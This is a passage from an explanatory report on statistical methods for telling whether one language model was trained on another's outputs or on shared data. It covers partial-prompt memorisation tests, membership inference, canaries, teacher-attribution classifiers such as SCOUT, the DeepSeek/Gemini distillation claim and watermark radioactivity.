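Unpublished material is safer, such as a brief the investigator has just written for an imaginary company. Suppose comparison models have an average similarity of 0.74 on both familiar topics and the new briefs, while A and B average 0.80 on the familiar topics. If A and B score 0.75 on the new briefs, most of the excess has disappeared, so it probably came from pages or examples about the familiar topics. If they still score 0.80, shared text about particular subjects can't explain the excess. General writing habits still could, and those might come from using the same contractors or from B learning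 from A.

### Completing a passage from its beginning

In a partial-prompt test, the investigator checks whether a model has memorised a passage by giving it the beginning and seeing whether it writes the rest. Anand tried this on seven openly available models with the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each MATH-500 problem. Exact-match scoring requires the model to reproduce the whole remainder, while ROUGE-L measures how many words the model's answer and the real remainder share in the same order. Anand flagged a problem as possibly memorised if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75.

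A model can pass the test without having seen the problem, because the ending may be easy to guess. To measure how often this happens, Anand used 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. Given 60% of the text, no model reproduced the rest exactly, but ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of cases. With 80%, exact match flagged 8.6% and ROUGE-L flagged 13.1%. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete when a model is given 80% of the text. Some of the models may have seen the 2025 problems, but exact match still flagged 6.2% of cases on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models.

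The number of remaining words also made a large difference on MATH-500. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exceeded the ROUGE-L threshold on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand recommends giving at most 60% of the text, leaving at least 15 words, and preferring exact match.

Easy endings can still cause false alarms when two models are tested, because an ending that is easy for A to guess is usually easy for B as well. Both models could therefore give false alarms on many more than the 0.7% of problems (0.086²) expected if each had an independent 8.6% chance of one.

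Anand compares each model with models from other families on the same problem and counts a flag only if the other families' median ROUGE-L score is below 0.5. This removed most flags for six of the seven models, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept a clear excess at every prompt length. The method suits a search for memory specific to one model. It can remove too much in a search for common sources, because all the families could complete a passage from a page that every developer collected. Investigators need similar passages that none of the models could have seen to distinguish this shared memory from easy guessing.

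The test also produces false negatives. Wu and colleagues, cited by Anand, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from that model's weights, yet the newer model completed only 2.6%. It may have kept some benefit from having seen the problems while losing the ability to recite them, although Anand says this is not proven. A and B may therefore both have learned from a passage that neither can complete.

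### Membership inference

An investigator can use membership inference to look for signs that a model was trained on a text it can't recite. The simplest version measures the probability the model gives each token, since training on a text makes its tokens more probable. The investigator also needs to know how probable the tokens would have been without that training, because predictable text gets high probabilities anyway.

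Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested such methods on models trained on the Pile and found that in most settings they barely did better than guessing. One reason is that a large model is trained on most of its text only a few times, so each document has little effect on the model. Another is that text outside the training data can overlap with text in it. For example, an article may be missing from the training data while several pages that quote it are included.

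Some earlier results looked better because researchers used old documents as members and documents from after the training cutoff as non-members. The two groups differed in subject and date, so a method could separate them without detecting any trace of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which simple classifiers that did not use the model beat the published methods on several such tests.

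Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference tests can't prove a developer used a particular text, because the tests' false positive rate is unknown. Measuring it requires the same model trained without the text, which nobody outside the company can produce. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve this, because other people quote and discuss the published version. The model may assign that version a higher probability even if the article itself was never in its training data. Zhang and colleagues accept some other kinds of proof, including random marks planted in a text before publication.

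Newer studies support part of this criticism but also show where the methods can work. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to test a strong method fairly. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that the methods can work when they combine evidence from many documents.

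Banaei and colleagues came closest to the missing comparison. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the same text in the same order, but inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The Allen Institute's released model showed how the model would behave without the inserted documents.

Training on a document once raised the probability the model assigned to each of its tokens by about 2% on average. But individual documents varied so much that, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents the model had not trained on, the main method found only 3.8% of those it had. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, which would raise a 10% probability that the model trained on a document to about 30%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the detection rate to 16.5%, but even that relied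 on a twin model that no outside investigator would have.

Combining documents helped much more. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. It needed 87 pairs when the only comparison was the public checkpoint from before this training stage. Repetition helped too, and the method detected most papers once the model had trained on them between four and eight times.

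In the same experiment, arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became about 4% more probable per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. That is nearly twice the extra effect of inserting a paper. An investigator who had no matched, unseen papers for comparison could easily mistake this general increase for evidence of training on a particular paper.

Membership inference will rarely settle why two closed commercial models produce similar outputs. It requires token probabilities and a close reference model, and the investigator would have to run it on both. Even two positive results would show only that both models had trained on the text or something very close to it.

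### Public canaries

Some public benchmarks include a canary, a random string in their files that developers can use to filter those files out of training data and others can use to check whether they did. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language model tests, has one. If two models can each complete the BIG-bench string from its first few characters, both probably trained on the benchmark's files or on pages that quote the string.

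Influence could explain this match only if A wrote the string somewhere and B's developer collected that text. Models have little reason to write the string unless someone asks. Suppose 40% of comparison models also reproduce it, and influence from A would make B repeat it 1% of the time. By the formula for shared mistakes, the likelihood ratio is (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4) / 0.4 ≈ 1.02, so the match is almost no evidence of influence. It would be far stronger evidence if B reproduced a canary planted only in A's outputs.

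We can learn little about the rest of a model's training data from a benchmark's public canary string. Two models may have trained on the same benchmark file, and one may still have been trained on the other's outputs. If neither model reproduces the string, both may have learned from copies of the benchmark that left it out.

### Web text that models wrote

AI-written pages make all these checks harder to interpret. If a search finds the shared slogan on a shop's website, the investigator still has to find out whether A wrote the page.

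Comparing old and new collections can help show where a phrase came from. C4 and the Pile both date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so a phrase in either almost certainly didn't come from a modern chatbot. If it appears only in the 2025 crawls that Xu and colleagues indexed, its origin is less clear. The counts also need adjusting for size. In an invented example, a phrase occurs twice in the Pile's 1.3 terabytes and 280 times in the 28 terabytes of newer crawls, so it is six to seven times as frequent in the newer text (10 occurrences per terabyte, up from about 1.5). Chatbots could explain the difference, but so could a fashion in advertising, or the Pile's having a different mix of texts from an ordinary web crawl.

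These indexes count pages without identifying who or what wrote them, so they can't show how much of the matching text is AI-written. The AI-written share of the whole web wouldn't show this either, because it could be small and still be very high among product descriptions.

The evidence from models' outputs is indirect. Jiang and colleagues found that the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen API models tended to be unusually similar even to those of other companies' models. This could be because many developers trained on GPT and Qwen outputs, or because GPT and Qwen simply gave the most conventional answers. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3's base model settled on favourite metaphors with less prompting than the Llama and OLMo models. They suggest that its pretraining data may have included more assistant-style text, which could have come from older chatbots or from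 examples that Alibaba added deliberately.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2026) compared models from five developers, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of content and form. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those the models moved apart. The overall meaning of their outputs, as measured by embeddings, became more alike. AI-written text in the training data may still be spreading ideas between models, but these results are hard to reconcile with it making their wording and layout more alike in general.

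### Models with known training data

The most informative control is to train models from scratch on known text and vary only what they share. Three pairs of models would separate the main possibilities:

| Pair | Pages in common | A's outputs in training | What the pair's similarity reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | The language, the task and human conventions |
| 2 | Half | None | The same, plus a common source |
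| 3 | Half | In one model's data | The same, plus any influence from A |

In the third pair, the second model would be A, and the first would train on A's outputs. The difference between pairs 1 and 2 measures the effect of shared pages, and the difference between pairs 2 and 3 measures the effect of A's outputs. All the models should be the same size and receive the same amount of training, and the experimenter should train each pair several times from different random starting points.

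Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) carried out part of this design in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. This is the study from Emily Wenger's laboratory at Duke that Kayser-Bril reported second-hand. They trained pairs of image models and pairs of small language models, controlling how much training data each pair shared. For the language models they used Shakespeare's works or simple children's stories, with six random starting points for each setting. In nearly all their experiments, models that shared more data also had more similar internal representations. Making the models' tasks more alike also increased similarity, and combining the two increased it most.

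Those results concern the models' internal numbers, not what they write. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) comes closer to outputs, reporting that when decision-making systems shared training data, the same people were reliably more likely to get bad outcomes from all of them. The tests used standard algorithmic fairness datasets, so they involved decisions about people, not generated text. It is hard to find a published experiment that varies the overlap between training corpora and then measures the similarity of generated answers. The work by Banaei and colleagues suggests that one is feasible for a model with a billion weights, at least for a late stage of training.

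Until someone runs that test, older models are an easier substitute. The models that Duan and colleagues tested have between 160 million and 12 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a searchable dataset. If they also prefer to call time a river, human writing is enough to explain the metaphor. If they don't, the result is weaker evidence against that explanation, because these models are smaller than modern ones and weren't trained as assistants.

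The prompt affects the results of such a comparison. When Fortier and colleagues simply asked Llama 3.1's base model to complete "time is", it produced images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt included three familiar metaphors as examples, the model strongly favoured rivers and thieves. With nature-themed examples instead, it shifted towards images such as mist and seeds. An investigator should therefore give the old and new models the same examples and try more than one set.

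Old base models can't explain habits that come from post-training. Qiu and colleagues scored how similar different models' answers are, where 1 means as close as repeated answers from one model and 0 means as far apart as random pairs of answers. Across 18 models, overall meaning scored 0.905, while openings scored 0.115 and closings 0.101. In the two training pipelines they followed stage by stage, conventions for opening and closing answers emerged during supervised fine-tuning. If A and B share an unusual opening formula, the investigator should therefore look first at post-training data. That data is public for the Tülu and OLMo models, but for most commercial models only the developer can check it.

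## Identifying a teacher model from a student's outputs

When a developer doesn't disclose its post-training data, an investigator can look for a teacher's habits in the student's writing. This only works if models have recognisable habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that they do, despite the high similarity scores between models. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then tested it on another 1,000 from each. It picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. All five models date from 2024, so the figure may differ for current ones.

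Two answers can be very similar and still easy to tell apart. For example, two summaries can make the same points while one opens with "Certainly" (typical of ChatGPT) and the other with "According to the text" (typical of Claude). A similarity score averages over the whole text, but a classifier can distinguish the models by just a few consistent differences.

Many of these differences are in word choice. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of every answer were shuffled. It was 73.1% when only the formatting was left, such as headings and bullet points. Even after another model had paraphrased all the answers, accuracy was 91.4%.

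Sun and colleagues also showed that a student can inherit a teacher's style. They trained one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These two students resemble each other because they had the same teacher, even though neither had taught the other.

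### Word overlap and sentence patterns

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of five. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the teachers were two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2. The tasks included summarising articles, answering questions and following instructions.

Text similarity alone identified the teacher barely better than guessing, with an average AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In one test, the true teacher, Llama 3 8B, had a word-overlap score of 0.54 with its student, while Llama 3 70B and Mixtral each scored 0.56. Choosing the candidate teacher for which the student's text was most predictable was also unreliable.

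Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with parts of speech. Their software replaces each word with its grammatical category, so "The river carries us" and "A thief robs you" both become determiner, noun, verb, pronoun. The method then has four steps:

1. Find the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' answers.
2. Record which of these patterns each answer contains.
3. Train a classifier to predict the teacher from the patterns.
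4. Run the classifier on the student's answers.

The grammar-based classifier's accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used words and short phrases reached 44% to 68%, and was slightly better on instruction-following. Some of these figures differ between the paper's text and its results table, but both show the same method was more accurate. Words therefore worked reasonably well in a classifier, which can learn which words distinguish the candidates, even though they were a poor basis for a raw similarity score. Switching from words to grammar improved the results less than using a classifier did.

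These accuracies could be turned into a likelihood ratio, but only for comparing the five teachers with each other. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of texts from Llama's students as "Llama" and gives the same label to 10% of texts from each other teacher's students. That label is then six times as likely if Llama was the teacher as if Mistral was. In a dispute, the investigator also needs to know how often the classifier labels a model's texts "Llama" when none of the five taught it, which the experiment didn't measure because it included no such student.

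### Naming a teacher when there is none

A closed-set method must choose from a fixed list. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the right answer isn't on the list. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to their five models, then each time trained a classifier on five of the six and gave it answers from the one left out. The classifiers labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, 76.0% of DeepSeek's as Phi-4's and 55.9% of ChatGPT's as Phi-4's.

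Sun and colleagues present these figures as a measure of similarity. Treating them as evidence of teaching would imply that GPT-4o learned from Phi-4, which Microsoft released about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Phi-4's training included a lot of machine-written text, so the resemblance more plausibly comes from Phi-4 learning from OpenAI's models, or from sources they share. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT, but 82.8% isn't good evidence of it, because the same procedure gives 55.9% for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and GPT-4o almost certainly didn't learn from Phi-4.

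Collecting more answers wouldn't help. The classifier would label most of another 10,000 Grok answers as ChatGPT's too, which would only make the investigator more certain that ChatGPT is the nearest match. A closed-set method needs a rule for when to reject all the candidates.

### Calibrating against the other candidates

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, propose a method called SCOUT that needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. SCOUT counts patterns of three to five parts of speech, including punctuation and formatting marks, in the first 2,000 characters of each answer. It then averages each candidate's counts over all the prompts to build a profile of that candidate. Some of the habits it detects are easy to see. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B writes headings such as "## Step 1", Qwen-3-8B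 keeps writing "let me", and in 140 of 200 answers Llama 3 70B told readers that it hoped its answer was correct.

SCOUT discards the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates. For each prompt i, it then measures how far model M's answer is from candidate k's profile:

distanceᵢ(M, k) = 1 − cosine(M's pattern counts on prompt i, k's profile)

A candidate with a very ordinary style will be close to almost every model. To allow for this, SCOUT measures how close the other candidates are to k, and uses them as examples of models that k didn't teach:

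centreᵢ(k) = average of distanceᵢ(j, k) over the other candidates j

spread(k) = standard deviation of distanceᵢ(j, k) over the other candidates and all prompts

score(k) = average over prompts of [distanceᵢ(student, k) − centreᵢ(k)] / spread(k)

The candidate with the lowest score is the suspected teacher. Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| Candidate | Student's average distance | Other candidates' average distance | Spread | Score |
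|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.05 | −2.4 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.04 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.05 | −0.8 |

The student is closest to B, but so is everyone else. Compared with the other candidates, it is unusually close only to A.

SCOUT chooses "none of these" when the gap between the two lowest scores is below a threshold. Here the gap is −0.8 − (−2.4) = 1.6, so with a threshold of 1.0, SCOUT names A. Suppose A was the teacher but the investigator left it off the list. If the other two scores stayed about the same (in practice they would shift somewhat), a closed-set method would name C, but SCOUT would reject both remaining candidates because the gap between them would be only 0.3.

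### How accurate the method is

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models with a documented teacher, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into two smaller models, and other groups then trained those further, mostly by reinforcement learning. Given ten candidate teachers and 200 prompts in each of four prompt sets, SCOUT chose R1 for all 12 models on every set. The grammar classifier from Wadhwa and colleagues identified R1 for 9 of the 12 models on each maths set but only 1 on each conversation set. Another language model, asked to judge the most likely teacher, was correct for 11 or 12 models on each maths set and at most one on each conversation set.

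A different approach compares the student with its own earlier version. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much distillation raised the probability the student assigns to each candidate teacher's text. In the paper's tests on released models with ten candidates, overlap in short word sequences identified the right teacher 33.3% of the time without the earlier version and 100% with it. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, this approach identified the right teacher for all 12 models on maths, but for none on one conversation set and four on the other. The earlier version must also predate the distillation. With a version from just afterwards, the approach identified R1 for only 3 of 12 models on maths, because both versions already had R1's output patterns.

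The 12 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because all 12 models descend from two parents and have the same teacher, so Galton's problem applies to this test too. SCOUT also couldn't answer "none of these" in the test on public models. Jang and colleagues included the two Qwen maths models that existed before the distillation, and counted SCOUT as correct if it didn't choose R1 for them. Since SCOUT had to choose a candidate, it must have named one of the other nine as the teacher each time.

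Jang and colleagues tested the option to name no teacher on students they had trained themselves, 19 for maths and 19 for conversation. Each student had one of three teachers, and the list of candidates also included a fourth model that had taught none of them. SCOUT named a teacher only if it picked the same candidate on two prompt sets. It identified the teacher of 18 maths students and 15 conversation students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT named no teacher for any student, but the grammar classifier, with a rejection rule added, falsely named one for 11 of the 19 maths students.

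Even with no errors among 19 students, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 15%. The threshold also works less well for new teachers than for new types of student. On maths, SCOUT made the right decision in 74 of 76 cases when Jang and colleagues held out one type of student while setting the threshold, but in only 58 of 76 when they held out a teacher. In a real dispute, the investigator will rarely have calibrated the test on students of the suspected teacher.

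A more convincing "none of these" option would require students of three kinds, in addition to those whose teacher is on the list:

- students whose teacher is missing from the list
- students trained only on human writing
- students whose teacher is missing but has a close relative on the list

The investigator would set the threshold so that SCOUT rarely identifies a teacher for these students, then check that threshold on other such students not used to set it. Jang and colleagues tested only the first kind of student this way.

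### Where the method fails

On one set of conversation prompts, SCOUT's results depended heavily on the share of patterns it discarded. It identified R1 for all 12 models when it discarded 10% or 15%, but for only five at 5% and one at 25%. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout. Someone who tried several settings on a disputed model could probably get more than one answer, so the plan written before the test should specify the setting.

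A more serious failure occurs when the candidates include other students of the same teacher. Jang and colleagues took seven models that had learned from R1 and tested each with the original ten candidates, then with the other six models added. SCOUT's correct answers fell from seven to one, as did those of the best language-model judge. The comparison with an earlier version still identified R1 for six of the seven. Calibration can correct for a candidate that is similar to every student, but it generally can't remove a special resemblance between one student and one candidate, which can exist when both learned from the same teacher.

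The gap rule doesn't solve this either. If two relatives of the true teacher are close to the student, the gap will be small and SCOUT won't name a teacher. If only one relative is on the list and the true teacher isn't, the gap may be large enough for SCOUT to name the relative as the teacher.

Later training can also hide a teacher. Jang and colleagues made two copies of each of 18 students they had trained, then trained each copy further on 800 answers, using a different new teacher for each copy. SCOUT identified the new teacher for 16 of the 36 resulting models after 40 answers, and for all 36 after 200. In a separate experiment, they retrained 18 models on 1,000 new answers each and removed the new teacher from the list of candidates to see whether SCOUT could still find the old one. By the end, it did so for six, as expected from guessing among three candidates. A developer could therefore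 disguise a model's teacher with fairly little further training, and a "none of these" result doesn't show that no candidate taught the model.

### Adding up weak evidence

A company that suspects a particular customer of distilling its model may have a record of the questions the customer asked, which would allow a more direct test. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) describes a test for this situation, which checks whether the suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning better than it would have without training on that reasoning.

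To find out what to expect, they trained 100 models, which they call shadow models. Qwen2.5-7B was the teacher, and Llama-3.2-3B was the starting point for every student. Fifty shadow models learned from Qwen's written reasoning, and the other 50, the "independent" models, learned only from the reference answers supplied with the questions. Each model trained on a random half of the 500 questions.

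For each question, Chen and Du measure the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of the teacher's reasoning. They then calculate how typical that value is of each group, and add up the results:

evidence from question i = log(density of the value among distilled models / density among independent models)

total evidence = sum over all 500 questions

A single question provides very little evidence of distillation. The AUC was 0.67, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of cases from independent models caught only 8.6% of those from distilled ones. But the total scores separated the two groups completely. In a simple model with normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.67 means that the groups differ by about 0.62 standard deviations per question. If the questions were independent, the groups' totals over 500 questions would differ by 0.62 × √500 ≈ 14 standard deviations.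 The questions aren't fully independent, because the same training affects every answer, but the separation would be clear even with far fewer independent questions.

Adding up the raw log-probabilities might also separate the groups, but it can't bound the false-positive rate. If a suspect averages −0.9 per token, we can't tell whether that is high, because some reasoning is easy for any model to predict. We also can't tell how often a model that never saw the teacher's text would score as high. The independent models supply this information:

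p = (1 + number of independent models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (number of independent models + 1)

With 50 independent models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, however extreme the suspect model's score is. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 independent models, which would be very expensive for models of commercial size.

The reliability of the p-value also depends on the choice of independent models. In this experiment, they were trained on reference answers, not on another teacher's reasoning. If the suspect's developer had used a public set of worked solutions written by a different model, the suspect would have learned to reason in long written steps. It might then assign higher probability to Qwen's reasoning than any of the 50 independent models did. In that case, the test would give p ≈ 0.02 and wrongly indicate that the developer had trained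 the suspect on Qwen's outputs.

Chen and Du's paraphrasing experiment suggests that this risk is real. Students trained on a reworded version of Qwen's reasoning scored between the distilled and independent models, and the test still flagged all of them at the 5% level. This helps catch developers who try to hide copying, but it also means that a model can be flagged just for scoring higher than the independent models, even if it doesn't resemble the distilled group. Testing a third group, trained on another teacher's reasoning about the same questions, would show how often the test flags models that didn't copy Qwen.

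The test also assumes that the suspect trained on the logged questions, using much the same procedure as the shadow models. Without logs, an investigator might try the method in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which looks for questions that a student answers with unusual certainty. On one Qwen model, the method detected 47% of the questions used in distillation while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It can't identify the teacher, because training on any teacher's answers to those questions could make the student unusually certain.

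### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What the investigator needs from the student | How it can reject every candidate | Innocent explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar classifier | Text | It can't, unless someone adds a rule | The teacher isn't on the list |
| SCOUT | Text | The gap between the two best candidates is too small | The named candidate is a relative of the teacher, or learned from the same data |
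| Comparison with an earlier version | Token probabilities from the student before and after the suspected distillation | No candidate has a large enough lead | The later training used other text in a similar style |
| Shadow models | Token probabilities or choices, the training questions and the starting model | The suspect scores like the independent models | The suspect learned from another teacher's reasoning |

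None of the four can by itself rule out a shared synthetic dataset. The ChatGPT dialogues that Sun and colleagues used, for example, are a public collection called UltraChat. A developer that trains on UltraChat will give its model some of ChatGPT's habits without sending ChatGPT a question. ChatGPT did influence that model, but indirectly, and an accusation that the developer collected the answers itself would be false.

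An investigator can partly test for shared training data by training a student on each public dataset that the suspect's developer might have used, and adding those students to the comparison models. If the suspect is no closer to the alleged teacher than those students are, a public dataset is enough to explain the resemblance. This test can't rule out the possibility that both developers used private datasets from the same contractor.

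### The claim that DeepSeek trained on Gemini's outputs

In late May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update of its reasoning model, without disclosing the sources of its training data. Sam Paech, a developer in Melbourne, then published what he said was evidence that DeepSeek had trained the model on outputs from Google's Gemini. *DeepSeek may have used Google's Gemini to train its latest model* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that his evidence was R1-0528's preference for words and expressions similar to those Gemini 2.5 Pro favours. iAfrica reports that Paech inferred that DeepSeek had switched from synthetic data based on OpenAI's models to data generated by Gemini. The developer behind SpeechMap, an evaluation tool, also said that DeepSeek's reasoning traces resembled Gemini's.

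Wiggers wrote that the word preferences were not "a smoking gun". The next day's headline in Gülen (2025), *Researchers suspect DeepSeek cloned Gemini data*, was less careful, and the line below it described R1-0528 as mimicking Gemini. That wording assumes the resemblance came from copying.

The claim has some strengths. It specifies a source, a recipient and a channel, and it fits the timeline, since Google had released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. A change from one version of R1 to the next is also better evidence than a resemblance seen in only one version, because it excludes habits that the older R1 already shared with Gemini.

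A match with Gemini is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model that never trained on Gemini's outputs would also appear closest to Gemini. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, most of Grok's answers looked like ChatGPT's when Grok wasn't an option, which suggests that such matches could be common for some models. As a hypothetical example, suppose Gemini is one of ten equally likely candidates, and a model trained on its outputs comes out closest to it 90% of the time. If other models did so only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and a match would raise the probability that Gemini was the teacher from 10% to 50%. If Gemini's vocabulary is typical of chatbots and other models come out closest to it half the time, the ratio is 1.8 and the probability rises only to about 17%.

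The change between DeepSeek's versions also needs a baseline. Other companies updated their models in the spring of 2025, and if those models moved towards Gemini's vocabulary by a similar amount, DeepSeek's shift would need no special explanation. New data from a shared contractor or a public dataset could produce the same shift.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders could have run a stronger test. They could have measured the probability that the January and May versions of R1 assign to new answers from Gemini, GPT, Claude and other candidates. The claim would have been far more convincing if the probability of Gemini's answers had risen much more from January to May than that of the other candidates' answers, and more than it rose when other companies updated their models. Even then, training on a public dataset of Gemini outputs could have explained the result.

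Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted the claim about R1-0528 since it was made. iAfrica mentions two earlier allegations: DeepSeek's V3 had appeared to identify itself as ChatGPT, and OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it had linked DeepSeek to distillation. Neither concerns Gemini, and the first is weak evidence even of distillation from ChatGPT, because many public web pages show a chatbot calling itself ChatGPT.

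According to The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*, a senior US official told Reuters in early 2026 that a newer DeepSeek model had probably been made by distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* notes that all three companies had complained of distillation by Chinese start-ups. These allegations may reasonably raise an investigator's starting odds of distillation, but they don't show whether R1-0528's vocabulary came from Gemini. The Insider also describes distillation as a stronger model evaluating the newer one's answers, which might pass on less of the stronger model's wording than training on its text would.

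If the official is right that there were four teachers, a method that identifies only one would give an incomplete answer at best. Jang and colleagues examined Dream-7B, whose documented training data includes answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that its style had moved towards both after that training.

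## Tests that fix the false-positive rate by design

The methods in the last section estimate false-positive rates from other models, so a poor choice of models gives a misleading rate. The tests below instead rely on a random choice that A's developer made, such as a secret key, the order of the training data or the random numbers that A's weights started from. Sharing a web page or contractor with A wouldn't expose B to that choice. If B has no connection to A, it can match the choice only by chance, and we can calculate the probability of that.

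### Why a random choice is enough

Suppose A's developer shuffled four documents into the order W, X, Y, Z before training. Models tend to remember recent training text better, so a copy of A should give Z the largest boost in probability and W the smallest. The investigator measures these boosts in B and ranks the documents. Four documents have 24 possible orders, so if B is unconnected to A, its ranking would match A's order with probability 1/24, or about 4%. This is true even if B trained on all four documents, because its ranking doesn't depend on A's shuffle.

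The software first scores how well B's probabilities fit A's true order. Thousands of documents have too many possible orders to list, so it shuffles them at random 999 times and recalculates the score each time. As in the earlier shuffling tests, the p-value is the share of all 1,000 orders, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one.

If B is unconnected to A, the true order and the 999 random orders are equally likely to score highest, so the true order has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so. If it does, p = 0.001. Shared web text may raise the probability B assigns to every document, but it can't favour the true order over the random ones.

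The p-value is not the probability that there was no influence, which also depends on the test's power and the prior odds. Suppose a test gives p ≤ 0.001 in 80% of cases with influence. Such a result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.001 = 800, so if the odds of influence were 1 to 9 before the test, they are about 89 to 1 after it. An investigator who tests many pairs of models still has to correct for the number of tests.

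The guarantee also fails if A's developer didn't choose the order of the documents at random. If the developer had sorted them by date, B might fit that order simply because it had also learned more from recent pages.

### Watermarked training text

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't see but someone with a secret key can detect. In the "green list" method, software uses the key and the last few tokens to choose part of the vocabulary at each step, say a quarter, and makes those "green" tokens more likely. In text without the watermark, about 25% of tokens will be green by chance.

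Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the pattern. Their test counts how often B's tokens are green. In an invented example, 2,700 of B's 10,000 tokens are green. Chance would give 2,500, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 43, so the excess is 4.6 standard deviations and p is about two in a million.

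Repeated phrases can invalidate this calculation. If "river" happens to be green after "is a", a model that writes "time is a river" 500 times will produce 500 green tokens from one chance assignment. Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination of tokens once, and skip combinations whose preceding tokens B could have copied from a watermarked prompt. When they tested a model that had never trained on watermarked text, using only its output text, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ without these rules and 0.42 with them, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give.

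In the main experiment, Llama 2's chat model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked pairs. Detection depended on what A's developer could see:

| What A's developer knows about B's training text | With B's token probabilities | With only B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Has a record of the outputs B's developer collected | p < 10⁻³⁰ when 1% is watermarked | p < 10⁻¹⁰ when 1% is watermarked |
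| Has no such record | p < 10⁻⁵ when 5% is watermarked | p < 10⁻⁵ when at least 10% is watermarked |

Token probabilities help because the developer can run watermarked text through B and check B's most likely next token at each point. With text alone, the test needed about 1.5 million tokens of B's output. When none of the training text carried the watermark, the tests gave p-values consistent with chance, so resemblance to the teacher's style did not cause false positives.

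The trace can be too weak to find. In one comparison, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, but about 0.04 when it depended on four. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace, raising a typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. For models trained on watermarked English, p-values also varied with the test language, from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.008 across four other languages.

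Pretraining may be harder to test than fine-tuning. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that the radioactivity test failed to detect watermarked benchmark questions inserted four times into 2 billion tokens of pretraining data, with p-values such as 0.61 and 0.13. The paper also notes that the test needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, which models from separate developers often don't. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that B's developer didn't use A's outputs.

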